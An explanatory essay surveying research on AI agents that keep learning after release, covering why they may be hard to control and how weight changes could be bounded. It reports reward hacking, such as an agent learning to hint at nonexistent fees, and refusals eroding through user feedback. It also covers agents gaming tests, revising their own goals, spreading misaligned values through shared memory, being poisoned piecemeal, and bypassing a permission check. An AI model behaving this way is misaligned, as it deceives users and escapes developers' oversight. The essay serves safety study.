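# Continual learning agents: why they might be hard to control, and whether AI labs can resist pressure to release them

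## What continual learning agents are and how this question arose

A continual learning agent is an AI system that keeps learning from its own experience after its developer releases it. It is called an agent because it can take actions, such as editing files, running programs and sending messages, as well as answer questions. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to produce more text, and these models generally stop learning before they are released. In the strongest form of continual learning, the agent changes its own weights, the numbers inside the model that store what it has learned and determine how it behaves.

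Fazl Barez's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) illustrates the appeal of continual learning with the example of a coding assistant whose training ended in January. The assistant knows nothing about a software library that came out in March, and it makes the same mistake on a customer's code even after a hundred corrections.

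### How labs make and release a model today

A model begins as random numbers, called weights. It predicts a piece of text, and the training program measures the error and nudges every weight in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats over a vast quantity of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant, so the lab trains it further. OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2025), says it first trains the model on ideal responses from people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Labs also use this later training to teach a model which requests to refuse.

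After that the lab freezes the weights, which means they do not change while people use the model. Barez describes the cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and remarks that people tend to overlook the freezing. To improve the model, the lab collects feedback, trains a new version, tests it and swaps it in for the old one. GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, had gone through five major updates of this sort by May 2025.

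Safety testing relies heavily on a model's weights staying fixed. When a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute tests a model for dangerous abilities, its report applies to the version the public will use because the two have the same weights. A learning agent's weights keep changing after the test, so the results go out of date.

### Four levels of learning

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by where the learning ends up. Suppose that on Monday morning a coding assistant writes a function that saves times in the local time zone. The user tells it that the team keeps all times in UTC, the international standard.

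A completely frozen system carries nothing over from one request to the next. If the user asks for a second function a minute later, the system uses local time again unless the request repeats the rule. Hardly any commercial assistant works this way now, but it is the baseline for the other levels.

An assistant that learns within a session does better. The correction stays in its context window, the text a model can take into account at once, and affects every answer for the rest of Monday. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* estimates that a window of 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) holds about as much text as a 300-page book. But the correction is lost when the user closes the session, and on Tuesday the assistant uses local time again.

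A system with fixed weights can keep the correction in stored memory, which consists of notes or records, usually text, that it saves and reads in later sessions. The assistant adds a line about UTC to a file on Monday and loads that file on Tuesday before starting work. Many coding agents and chatbots already have something like this. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from January 2026, compares such a system to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his skin.

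Weight-based learning changes the model itself. Monday's correction becomes a training example, and an update adjusts the weights to make code using UTC the more likely output. On Tuesday the assistant doesn't need a note. But if the user later joins a team that wants local time, there is no note to delete, so somebody would have to retrain the model.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also describe the levels mathematically. After turn *t* of session *s*, the system has an internal state *z*(*s*,*t*), which can include the conversation so far, any stored notes and the weights. The system draws its answer to an input *x* from a probability distribution *p*( · | *z*(*s*,*t*), *x*), so the odds of each possible answer depend on both the state and the input. In a frozen system, the state stays at its starting value *z*(0,0), so the odds depend on *x* alone, and the same input gives every user the same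 odds on any day. In a learning system, an update rule computes the next state from the latest input, the system's output and any feedback. Two copies that are identical at release will therefore start to differ as soon as they interact with different users. The system's answers also influence what people ask it later, which creates a feedback loop.

Definitions of "continual learning" vary. Pacchiardi and colleagues apply the term to all three levels above the frozen one, including learning that vanishes when the session ends. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, which opens a series of posts on the web forum LessWrong, requires persistent updates during deployment and treats a very long context window as a weak case. The narrower sense is more useful here because persistence is what matters for control and liability. In this sense, continual learning is lasting change in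 a deployed system's behaviour, produced by its own experience in use. Stored memory and weight-based learning both qualify. A lab's release of a new version and a one-off retraining ordered by a customer do not, and Pacchiardi and colleagues also exclude them because they lack continuous, autonomous adaptation to experience.

However, it is easy to qualify as a continual learning agent. The LessWrong series uses "effective continual learner" only for an agent that updates constantly, picks up useful abilities efficiently and keeps its old ones. Its opening post says current models are very weak by that standard.

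### Catastrophic forgetting

The hard part has been keeping old abilities. New training can overwrite what a network learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that researchers first saw in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. It happens because a neural network spreads all its skills over the same weights. Training changes those weights to reduce the error on the new examples, without accounting for damage to skills that those examples don't exercise. After a month of learning from one team's web code, the assistant might have become worse at databases without anyone intending it.

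Labs have partial remedies. They can mix old training material in with the new, or penalise the model for moving its outputs too far from those of the original. They can also leave the main model alone and train a small set of extra weights on top, which is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. According to Transformer, this suits small updates but cannot handle larger changes of skill. Google's Titans design attaches a small memory module to a frozen core model, and the module adjusts its own weights in real time when it receives surprising input.

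Sources disagree about how serious a problem forgetting still is. Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the history of the field, says roughly the opposite. It says that larger networks suffer less interference between tasks, that pretrained networks forget less than ones trained from scratch, and that the advantage of pretraining grows with size. It also cites work showing that "forgotten" knowledge often survives in a network's inner layers, and that retraining only the output layer can recover it. Its most persuasive evidence is that labs routinely train one model in several stages on very different material, and today's models would not work if each stage erased the one before. This is a good argument that forgetting is not inevitable, but it applies less to deployed agents. A lab chooses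 the material for each stage and can check the result afterward, while a deployed agent would learn from whatever its users brought.

Several problems besides forgetting have held back weight-based learning. A day of use yields little data worth training on, and *When Memories Get Good* reports that people who try to update weights on the fly usually end up with either catastrophic forgetting or very small changes. It is also often unclear what a model should learn from a conversation, since a user who accepts a suggestion may have liked it or may have been in a hurry. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that existing methods still depend on people to feed the model neatly packaged data. Training frequently, or keeping different weights for different users, costs money and is technically awkward. Keeping notes in a text file avoids nearly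 all of these problems, which partly explains why stored memory reached the market first.

### What makes one learner riskier than another

Two continual learning agents can pose very different risks. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the LessWrong series, begins by distinguishing bounded from unbounded updates, legible from inscrutable updates, and individual from shared memories.

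A bounded update keeps a system within a set distance of the version that was tested. Barez's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay suggests a rule of this type, with automatic retesting for any model that moves too far. The rule is meant to address drift, a gradual change in a system's abilities or tendencies away from those of the tested version. Without a bound, small daily changes can add up to a large difference over a year.

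Legibility describes how well people can understand the record that learning leaves behind. The line about UTC is legible because people can read, edit and delete it. A shift in several billion weights is not legible, and Barez compares removing a harmful pattern from them to brain surgery that nobody yet knows how to perform reliably. Stored memories aren't always legible either. Some experimental systems save them as compressed arrays of numbers instead of sentences, and a person can read those no better than weights, even though the model stays frozen.

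Stored memory and weight changes can each stay with one user or feed a central system that serves everyone. If the coding assistant learns separately for each team, a bad habit harms only that team, but the lab may have as many different systems to monitor as it has customers. If the learning is shared, the lab has only one system to test, but a bad habit that testing misses reaches every customer at once.

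Much of the disagreement about continual learning comes from people picturing different combinations of these properties. An agent that only keeps a short, private file of notes is one of the mildest kinds of learning system. People are alarmed by the idea of an agent that rewrites its weights without limit, in a form no one can read, and passes the result to millions of users.

### The exchange on LessWrong

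Interest in continual learning grew through 2025. In June the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a huge problem for language models and did not expect a solution within a few years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in August that the problem might be less difficult than it seemed, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. A keynote at a conference on lifelong learning, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), discussed what a solution would mean for testing and alignment (the work of making an AI system's aims match its developers' intentions). *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, by the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025), examined regulation and liability. In December 2025 Wilf-Townsend wrote that no lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use,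 though the coding company Cursor was already updating a narrower model several times a day.

On January 5, 2026, Peter McCluskey posted a question on LessWrong, *Continual Learning Achieved?*, in response to a rumour from an anonymous account on X. He thought the rumour might be well informed, and that it pointed to an important advance and perhaps a more important increase in secrecy. He also asked whether companies had any real incentive to release such a model, since they could perhaps raise all the money they needed while selling weaker ones. The rumour was very weak evidence, as one reply said the account was notorious for making things up. The discussion under the post is more useful because it is about what a lab would do if it had a continual learner, whether or not one existed in January.

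One commenter argued that a lab with a full solution to continual learning would face heavy commercial pressure to release it as soon as possible. The lab could charge more than $10,000 a month for an AI remote worker, or use the system to raise its valuation in the next funding round. Since no such product had appeared, the commenter guessed that the labs had made some progress but had not solved the problem.

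A second commenter hoped that labs could resist the pressure, since these learners are very difficult to control and "even mundane liability might be really serious". Mundane liability means ordinary legal claims, such as one from a customer whose records the agent has ruined, rather than responsibility for a catastrophe. The commenter also thought a system might be unreleasable for purely technical reasons. Each installation might be very expensive and need a dedicated maintenance crew, and a lab might not want to build a consulting business to supply the crews.

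The first commenter shared the hope, but not equally for every lab. The commenter had little confidence in OpenAI after it had to withdraw a ChatGPT update that flattered users in 2025, and more in Anthropic, partly because of its safety framework, the published policy on which tests and protections must come before development or release. The two commenters nearly agreed about the maintenance crew. The first said that a sufficiently capable learner ought to maintain itself, so a system that needs a crew is not a full solution. The second accepted this and described an intermediate arrangement in which the lab runs the learner internally under constant supervision and sells access only to snapshots, fixed copies taken at one moment, after a delay and provided that they leak no secrets. Another participant raised the cost of computing. If continual learning takes as much computing as the original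 training, a lab could afford a few learners for itself but not a personal one for each customer.

None of them offered evidence, but their exchange contains three independent claims. The first is that an agent that keeps learning after release is hard to control. The second is that ordinary legal liability for what it does could be serious. The third is that labs may be unable to hold such an agent back because it would be worth so much. The second commenter's hope depends on the first two claims, which would give a lab selfish reasons to wait. The third claim casts doubt on whether those reasons would outweigh $10,000 a month from every customer.

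## The case that self-updating agents are hard to control

The developer is the last to shape a frozen model, because its weights don't change after the final tests. The LessWrong series *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, by Rohan Subramani, Rauno Arike and five co-authors, calls this the last-mover advantage of safety work. Developers lose this advantage with an agent that learns on the job, because its users and tasks keep shaping it after the developer has finished.

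"Hard to control" here means that the developer cannot reliably predict how the agent will behave next month or correct it when it goes wrong. This can happen without the agent resisting anyone. The argument rests on six mechanisms, most of which would affect even an agent whose only aim was to do its job well.

### The job decides what the agent learns

A lab chooses the tasks it trains a model on, so it can drop a task that turns out to reward cheating, or add examples of good conduct to offset a bad influence elsewhere. An agent that keeps learning after deployment learns from whatever tasks its users give it. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani and colleagues describe deployment as another phase of training, in which the new objective is success at the job. They expect the agent to become more like the kind of agent that succeeds at that job.

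That would be harmless in many jobs, but it becomes a problem when a job rewards the wrong thing. People who bill by the hour can grow less honest about their hours, and people whose income depends on clicks may come to care less about what is true and more about what gets attention. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that comes to favour publishable findings over independent replication.

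A company might use a learning agent to handle cancellations and score each conversation by whether the customer stays. If hinting at a nonexistent fee keeps more customers than clearly explaining the product's merits, the agent's updates will reinforce the hints, because the update rule strengthens whatever came before a high score. Nobody at the company has to ask for this or even know about it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. It happens inside labs too, but there the developer can study the faulty task and remove it. A lab with ten thousand business customers would face ten thousand scoring systems that it did not design and may have no right to see.

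What an agent learns on one job may also change how it behaves on others. Training on a narrow task sometimes produces broadly bad behaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment, and Subramani and colleagues note that it has many unexpected triggers. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a related but less serious case, in which rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" style of conversation made it bring up goblins more often. If developers cannot foresee how a model will generalise from data they chose, they are even less likely to foresee how it will generalise from data they have never read.

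The length of a task also affects what an agent learns from it. An agent that gets feedback on every reply learns to write good replies, while one that gets feedback at the end of a three-week project learns whatever sequence of steps led to a good result, including steps that no one looked at. Subramani and colleagues suspect that long tasks would push agents towards reasoning backwards from outcomes. They don't measure this, and they say that how far agents would drift this way depends on whether the updates are bounded.

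### Safety training sits in the weights that keep changing

Training spreads a model's tendency to refuse to write malware across the same weights that hold its knowledge of programming. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, Fazl Barez says that no firewall separates "safety weights" from "capability weights". New training can therefore weaken refusals unless the training examples include refusals.

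This is catastrophic forgetting applied to behavior, so progress against forgetting should help. Researcher Stephanie Chan wrote in the February 2026 version of her keynote slides, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, that forgetting is less of an issue now. An agent that keeps its programming skills through a year of updates might also keep refusing what it was trained to refuse.

But continual learning protects an agent's skills better than its refusals. A coding agent writes code all day and is penalised when the code fails, but it may be asked for malware only once a month and gets no reward for refusing. Methods for preventing forgetting also tend to protect performance on earlier tasks rather than safe behaviour, according to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026). The paper cites evidence that even training on harmless data can weaken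 safety, and suggests that the cause is structural. Labs could in principle redo the safety training after each batch of updates, but Chan argues that reinforcement learning on that scale is too expensive to repeat.

Refusals can also fail even when the weights behind them remain intact. Samuel Knoche points out in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that a trained refusal depends on how the model sorts the world into concepts such as "harm" and "deception". An assistant that spends six months working with security teams might come to see requests for attack code as routine maintenance. Its tendency to refuse harmful requests could be as strong as ever, but it would no longer classify these requests as harmful.

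### A toy model of fading refusals

Barez describes how refusals might erode without any attacker. Some users push back when an assistant refuses, and many of them have a good reason, such as testing the security of a client's systems. An assistant that learns from user satisfaction will find that giving in usually works out well. A toy model with made-up numbers illustrates this effect.

Suppose an agent refuses one kind of risky request with probability

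*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

where *x* is a single adjustable number that stands in for all the weights affecting refusal. The agent refuses 90% of the time when *x* is about 2.2, half the time when *x* is zero, and 10% of the time when *x* is about −2.2.

Users give the agent one point for complying and nothing for refusing, so its average score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that it refuses. As *x* increases, *p* rises at the rate *p*(1 − *p*) and the average score falls at the same rate. To raise the score, each training update therefore lowers *x* by this rate times a small step size, or 0.01*p*(1 − *p*) if the step size is 0.01.

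The number of updates follows from the fact that 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) equals e^*x* + 2 + e^(−*x*). Lowering *x* by a tiny amount d*x* takes 100(e^*x* + 2 + e^(−*x*)) d*x* updates. A refusal rate of 90% corresponds exactly to *x* = ln 9, and a rate of 10% to *x* = −ln 9. Adding up the updates between those two points gives

100 × [2(9 − 1/9) + 4 ln 9] ≈ 2,657

or about 2,660 updates.

| Refusal rate | Updates since release |
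|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 80% | 676 |
| 50% | 1,328 |
| 20% | 1,981 |
| 10% | 2,657 |

The decline starts slowly. After 100 updates the agent still refuses 89.1% of the time, a change that a small test would probably miss. Refusals fall almost eight times as fast at the midpoint as at the start. Stronger safety training before release only delays the decline. An agent that begins at 99% needs roughly 9,500 updates to fall to 90%, because it rarely complies and so rarely receives the reward for complying.

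Whether an agent learns to comply more or refuse more depends on what its score omits. Suppose a satisfied user is worth one point, and one act of compliance in 1,000 leads to a harm worth −5,000 points. Complying is then worth 1 − 5 = −4 points on average, and an agent that received those points would refuse more and more. But the victim usually isn't part of the conversation, and the user who did the harm may have been delighted with the answer, so the agent scores one point every time it complies.

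The figure of 2,660 is not a forecast, because the step size is arbitrary and halving it doubles the count. A real model has billions of weights and meets many kinds of request, so lessons from one kind would strengthen or weaken its response to others. The toy agent also follows the average score exactly, whereas a real one would learn from a noisy sample of users, some of whom would mark it down for reckless answers. The toy developer never mixes in fresh examples of refusal, limits how far *x* can move or repeats the test. The toy model does support Barez's narrower point that ordinary, well-meaning users can train a safeguard away if the learning signal leaves out the harm that the safeguard prevents.

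### Tests describe a version that users no longer meet

The notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues makes it clear why a test goes out of date. In that notation, *p*( · | *z*(*s*,*t*), *x*) is the distribution of the system's answers to an input *x* after turn *t* of session *s*. (These are not the *p* and *x* of the toy model.) If *U* stands for the update rule, then each interaction produces the next state:

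*z*(*s*,*t*+1) = *U*(*z*(*s*,*t*), *x*, *y*, *r*)

where *y* is the system's output and *r* is the feedback it receives.

Before release, testers feed the system a set of inputs and count the bad answers. This estimates probabilities under *p*( · | *z*(0,0), *x*), the distribution for the starting state. The estimate stays valid for a frozen model, but a learning system in session 90 answers from *p*( · | *z*(90,*t*), *x*). To predict the later distribution, the testers would need to know the update rule and everything the system had processed in between. They can't try every possible history, because even if each interaction could take only ten forms, 20 interactions would allow 10^20 histories.

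Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that testers can count on similar states leading to similar behaviour. If they could, testing a sample of an agent's possible histories would be enough. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences grow exponentially. Suppose the gap between two copies of an agent widens by 10% per session. A difference of one part in a million would grow a millionfold in about 145 sessions, and measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast of the agent's behaviour by only about 72 sessions.

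A sample could also mislead testers because some systems have several attractors, regions that nearby paths enter and then stay in. A hundred trial runs might all settle into good behaviour while a rarer sequence of experiences would lead to a different attractor. No number of good runs can prove that there is no bad attractor. Pacchiardi and colleagues call both chaos and multiple attractors plausible for learning agents and say that only experiments can show how common or severe these problems are. The simpler argument, that measuring an agent in one state does not show how it behaves in another, holds without either of them.

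In Barez's more everyday example, testers find before release that a coding assistant has only a limited ability to exploit known software flaws. The assistant then spends six months learning from security researchers who discuss such flaws for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Barez says a finding that a model gives no real help with biological weapons can become outdated in the same way.

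Frequent retesting is the natural response, but Chan's keynote identifies two difficulties. First, current tests cost too much to run continually. In one of the keynote's scenarios, each Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. Second, the agent could learn from the tests. If its behaviour during a test influences its next update, it may get better at passing that test without becoming any safer in ordinary use.

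Long memories also make agents harder to test before release. Testers can fill an agent's memory with invented records, but Subramani and colleagues doubt that testers could reproduce months of real ones, in which each entry depends on how the agent acted on earlier entries. Monitors used after release become less reliable as the agent changes, because developers tune them to the version they tested.

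A frozen model can become unsuitable for its job as the world changes, and *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that frozen models are therefore no safer than self-updating ones. But a frozen model's old test results still describe it accurately, so the developer can reason from them.

### An agent may revise its own goals

In the mechanisms described so far, the agent's surroundings change it. Subramani and colleagues add that an agent might also change its own goals by thinking about them.

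Suppose a developer has trained an agent to be helpful and to avoid harm, and a manager asks it to search employees' private messages for the source of a leak. The two goals conflict, and the agent concludes that loyalty to the employer should settle such questions. A model without memory loses that conclusion when the session ends and returns to its original balance of goals, but a learning agent can save the conclusion and start from it next time. After a hundred such cases, loyalty to the employer could have grown from a way to resolve one dilemma into the agent's leading principle.

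The researcher Richard Ngo calls this kind of change value systematisation, in which an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. People do this too. For example, someone with ordinary moral intuitions may become a utilitarian, who cares mainly about maximising welfare, and find that this principle accounts for most of their old intuitions but overrules a few. The result can be admirable, such as concern for animals, or appalling, such as the view that it would be right to end all suffering by killing everyone. Subramani and colleagues worry mainly that no one can predict which kind of result a given agent would reach.

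Subramani and colleagues argue that an agent might come to question its goals because planning already involves asking whether each subgoal is worth pursuing, and the agent could extend this habit to the goals those subgoals serve. They admit that this last step is less obvious. An engineer, for example, can think hard about how to build a bridge without asking whether bridges are worthwhile. They also list things that might prompt an agent to question its goals. One is Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, in which the company says it hopes Claude will reflect on its values and come to endorse them. A change of beliefs could also prompt it. The philosopher Derek Parfit decided that personal identity involves nothing beyond psychological continuity, and then argued that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people's. An agent that valued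 conscious welfare, and later decided that consciousness was an illusion, would face a similar question about what to value next.

Seth Herd, a co-author of the series, argues in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* that this requires only enough memory for an agent's conclusions about its goals to have a lasting effect.

Safety researchers disagree about how much an agent's goals would change if it reflected on them. Subramani and colleagues surveyed a handful of these researchers for *Perspectives on continual learning* (2026). Eight of nine expected learning agents built on language models to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this to cause significant goal drift in the first such agents able to do most jobs. One respondent thought that conflicting goals or unfamiliar situations might prompt reflection, and that an agent with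 a single, unified goal would have less reason to change it. The survey was small and, by its organisers' account, low-effort, so it is better evidence that researchers disagree than of how much goals would drift.

The same post summarises a more general argument from the researcher Steven Byrnes that people cannot reliably make their future selves keep their current values, and that an AI that kept learning could not do so either, even if its values were good at the start. Byrnes has in mind a hypothetical AI that works much more like a brain than today's language models do, so the argument applies only loosely to the agents that labs are likely to build next. Of the six mechanisms, this one depends on the most unproven steps.

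### One fault can reach every copy

A lab may run thousands of copies of an agent, and it is wasteful for each to learn the same lesson separately. Subramani and colleagues expect copies to share memories or even weight updates. Coding agents that work on the same project and read the same notes file already share memories in a small way.

Agents that share what they learn can all fail at once. Suppose that a week of learning has a 1% chance of giving an agent a serious fault, and that a lab runs 1,000 agents. If they learn separately, about ten go wrong each week, and the chance that all of them do is practically zero. If they share a single update, all 1,000 go wrong together in one week out of 100, and none do in the other 99. The average is still ten faults a week, but when the shared update is faulty, no healthy copies remain to take over the work. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026)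 raises the same concern about fleets of robots, where using a common version of the model can cause correlated errors.

Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that some faults can help themselves spread. For example, an agent might occasionally, in certain contexts, object to how its developer treats AI systems. Usually this has little effect, but now and then the agent leaves a note in shared memory that encourages later copies to take up the cause. Unlike most quirks, a desire for long-term influence gives an agent a reason to pass it on, because future copies that share the desire will help to fulfil it. Tendencies of this type could therefore become more common even if they were so rare at release that testers never saw one.

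Mallen calls the risk speculative and says that no one has seen a clear example. A critic commenting on the post argues that the same process should already have appeared during training, because training selects strongly for whatever scores well and the selection of text notes is weaker. If training hasn't produced an agent that seeks power, the critic says, notes probably won't either, and the first faults to spread are more likely to be careless work and cheating on tasks. Mallen replies that work done after release has lasting consequences and training exercises don't, so an agent has more reason to think about the long term after release. The critic accepts part of this but still considers dangerous text notes unlikely with current models, and is less sure about forms of memory that don't exist yet.

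The critic is more convincing about present systems, because the dangerous scenario requires both an unusual motive and a memory that can preserve it. But the sloppiness and cheating that the critic predicts will spread would be bad enough for customers. Subramani and colleagues also point out that the mechanisms could compound. An agent might pick up a bad tendency from its job, turn it into a general aim through reflection, and pass that aim to other copies.

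### Harmful lessons can arrive in pieces

The problems described so far could all happen by accident, but a learning agent can also be attacked in a new way, because anyone who can talk to it can help train it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) lists both deliberate data poisoning and accidental unlearning as ways a safe model can drift into unsafe behaviour.

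Many developers let customers retrain a model on their own data, and the developers can scan all the examples before training begins. A continual learner instead learns from one conversation at a time. Subramani and colleagues argue that this makes harmful material much harder to detect, because each piece can look innocent even when the pieces are harmful together. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine an attacker who disguises this gradual training as ordinary chemistry tutoring. Every survey respondent who answered the question expected continual learning to give attackers more opportunities of this kind. This was one of only three numerical questions, out of 18, on which all the answers fell on the same side.

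Continual learning would also weaken the protection that comes from filtering training data. Labs sometimes leave dangerous material out of a model's original training data so that it never acquires the knowledge. A frozen model can read such material later but can absorb only so much in one session, whereas a learning agent could study it for months. Some survey respondents thought filtering would remain useful for shaping a model's early tendencies. Subramani and colleagues agree, but expect it to do much less to prevent misuse.

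A harmful lesson is hard to remove once it has reached the weights, because each update builds on the weights that earlier updates produced. If a lab discovers in June that an attacker misled the agent in March, subtracting the March update would still leave its influence on every update since. The lab can go back to a copy from February, but then it also loses three months of useful learning. Gong and colleagues warn that removing the original source may also not undo its effects on tools or later models that the agent helped to produce.

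### What changes when the weights stay frozen

Many of today's agents learn only by keeping notes, so it matters how much of this argument applies to them. Gong and colleagues write the lasting state of a self-improving system as *S* = (*B*, *A*, *θ*), where *B* is the computing environment it runs in, *A* is everything it has saved, including memories, skills and tools, and *θ* is its weights. An agent that learns only by keeping notes changes *A* but not *θ*.

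Only the overwriting of safety training strictly requires a change to *θ*. If the weights are frozen, the trained refusals remain in them, and deleting the notes brings back the tested version. But the refusals may still fail while the notes are in place. Herd argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) that an agent's effective alignment can change as it accumulates beliefs and habits in memory. A false note that a client has approved all security tests could lead a frozen model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Bad lessons, however, are hard to remove mainly in weight-based learning, because people can usually find and delete a note.

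The other mechanisms don't require weight changes. An agent that keeps whichever notes improve its score will adapt to a badly designed job. Tests of the agent go out of date as its notes change, because the notes are part of the state *z*. A text file can hold a revised goal, a fault that several copies share, or a lesson that an attacker supplies one sentence at a time. Subramani and colleagues point out one way in which text is worse than weights. If everything an agent has learned is in ordinary files, those files are much easier to copy to another system than a large model's weights.

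Later training can also put the content of an agent's notes into a model's weights. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that discovers how to finish a repair by bypassing a permission check. It gets a high score and saves the method as a reusable skill. The skill is then used in other tasks, and the developer eventually trains a new model on records of that successful work. The new model may then take the same shortcut without consulting any file, so deleting the saved skill would not stop it.

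## The case that learning after release can be kept within bounds

There are two replies to the argument that a learning agent is hard to control. One is that an agent can learn enough from written notes and long documents, so labs do not need to change its weights after release. The other is that the weights will change, but labs could limit, check or undo the changes.

### Learning without changing the weights

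*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay by the LessWrong user HunterJay, describes how an agent with frozen weights could learn a job. While the agent works, everything it comes across stays in its context window. When it finishes, it writes a few short notes that every later session loads, such as a reminder that the company prefers German. It also writes detailed documentation that later sessions can search.

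Coding agents already work roughly like this, but HunterJay thinks current models are bad at writing and using notes. To write a good note, a model has to work out which of its knowledge came from the current job and guess how a fresh copy will read the note. Labs could train models to do this, though HunterJay has not tried it. After a model finished a task and wrote its notes, a fresh copy would use them on further tasks, and the training score would combine all the results, minus a penalty for long notes. HunterJay suggests making about 89% of the further tasks similar to the first, 10% unrelated and 1% identical. The unrelated tasks would teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply.

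The essay also estimates how long an agent's notes would fit in its context window. If the window holds a million tokens and the current task needs half of it, 500,000 tokens are left for notes. An agent that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens about each would fill that space in 50 days. If it wrote only 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days. By then the lab would have released a better model, which could inherit the notes, condense them and carry on. The agent would get to know the job through its notes and become more capable with each new model.

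Several writers reached similar conclusions in February 2026. AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz expected context and "skills" (saved instructions for a type of task) to solve most of the problem within the year. He added that anyone who trained lessons into a model's weights would have to start again when the next model came out, or stay one model behind. AI policy writer Dean Ball described how Claude Opus 4.6 looked through his old projects and brought up problems from months earlier, such as an awkward step in preparing a dataset. He thought a software engineer would pick up the same sort of knowledge over weeks on the job. Economist Samuel Hammond argued that text in the context window makes a model behave as if its weights had changed, without the privacy problems of permanently storing users' data in the model.

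Text memory still causes mundane mistakes. According to *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, Claude's memory system routinely leads it to bring up irrelevant things, such as connecting a question about fruit flies to the user's job search. HunterJay expects these mistakes to become rarer as labs train models to use memory.

### Why notes may not be enough

Steven Byrnes believes that some kinds of learning cannot happen in a context window, however long it is. Suppose a lab removed all linear algebra from a model's training data and then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that went beyond the books.

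Byrnes's reason is that the ideas in linear algebra build on one another. Eigenvectors make no sense to someone who doesn't understand matrix multiplication. A language model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. Every pass uses the same weights, which in this case contain no linear algebra. Byrnes argues that the model would have to work up from the basics within every pass. Writing notes to itself would not help, because it would have to understand those in a single pass too. But a human student's brain would change over several months, and sentences that once meant nothing to her would become easy to read.

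A critic replied that the model could put each new insight into words that the early layers could process quickly in later passes, so that the remaining layers could build on it. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations that suited it. Byrnes doubted that any text could explain eigenvectors within a single pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra. The critic agreed that current models were bad at this kind of learning. Byrnes said that nobody had run the experiment, so both were reasoning from the design of the models.

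However, Byrnes is describing something much more demanding than most jobs. In a passage that Subramani and colleagues quote, he compares it to how people since 30,000 BC have invented new fields, and then further fields that build on them. He also thinks a model has already read so much code that it doesn't need to learn anything new to complete a programming task that takes a person eight hours. An agent that answers a company's phones needs to remember the refund rules, and nothing in Byrnes's argument suggests that notes wouldn't be enough for that. Subramani and colleagues think bounded and legible learning may be enough for most work, while problems such as cancer research might need unbounded changes to the weights.

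Dwarkesh Patel makes a more commercial argument in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). Labs improve their models on tasks they can replay thousands of times, such as adding a feature to a copy of a program. Nobody can replay an election or a court case a thousand times to learn which move won it. A model would have to learn such work from small amounts of real experience, which deployed models are already getting. Patel says that labs use 30–50% of their computing to run models for users, and that this does almost nothing to improve the models. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship. He argues that adding every user's lessons to an ever-growing context would not scale, and that compressing experience into weights helps a learner generalise.

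Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed argue in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that any agent's approximations of the world need continuous updating because the world is so much more complex than the agent.

Patel is mainly concerned with what a lab's central model could learn from millions of users, while HunterJay asks how one agent could learn one job. A lab could do both by letting agents keep notes as they work and training the next central model on records of their work. Patel gives a good reason to put experience into the weights eventually, but that reason doesn't justify releasing the updated model before anyone has tested it.

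### Limiting how far the weights can move

If the weights do change after release, a developer could limit how far. The limit on drift that Barez proposes in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay requires a way to measure distance from the tested version. Comparing the weights themselves is easy but not very informative, since a small change in some of them can matter more than a large change in others. It is more useful to compare the two versions' answers. A standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for an input *x* is

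*D*(*x*) = Σ *p*_new(*y*|*x*) ln[*p*_new(*y*|*x*) / *p*_tested(*y*|*x*)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers *y*. It is zero if both versions give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as the new version favours answers that the tested one rarely gave. The developer could average *D* over many inputs and pause learning when the average passed a limit. It could also apply a limit within each session, switching to the tested version once the agent's answers had diverged too far.

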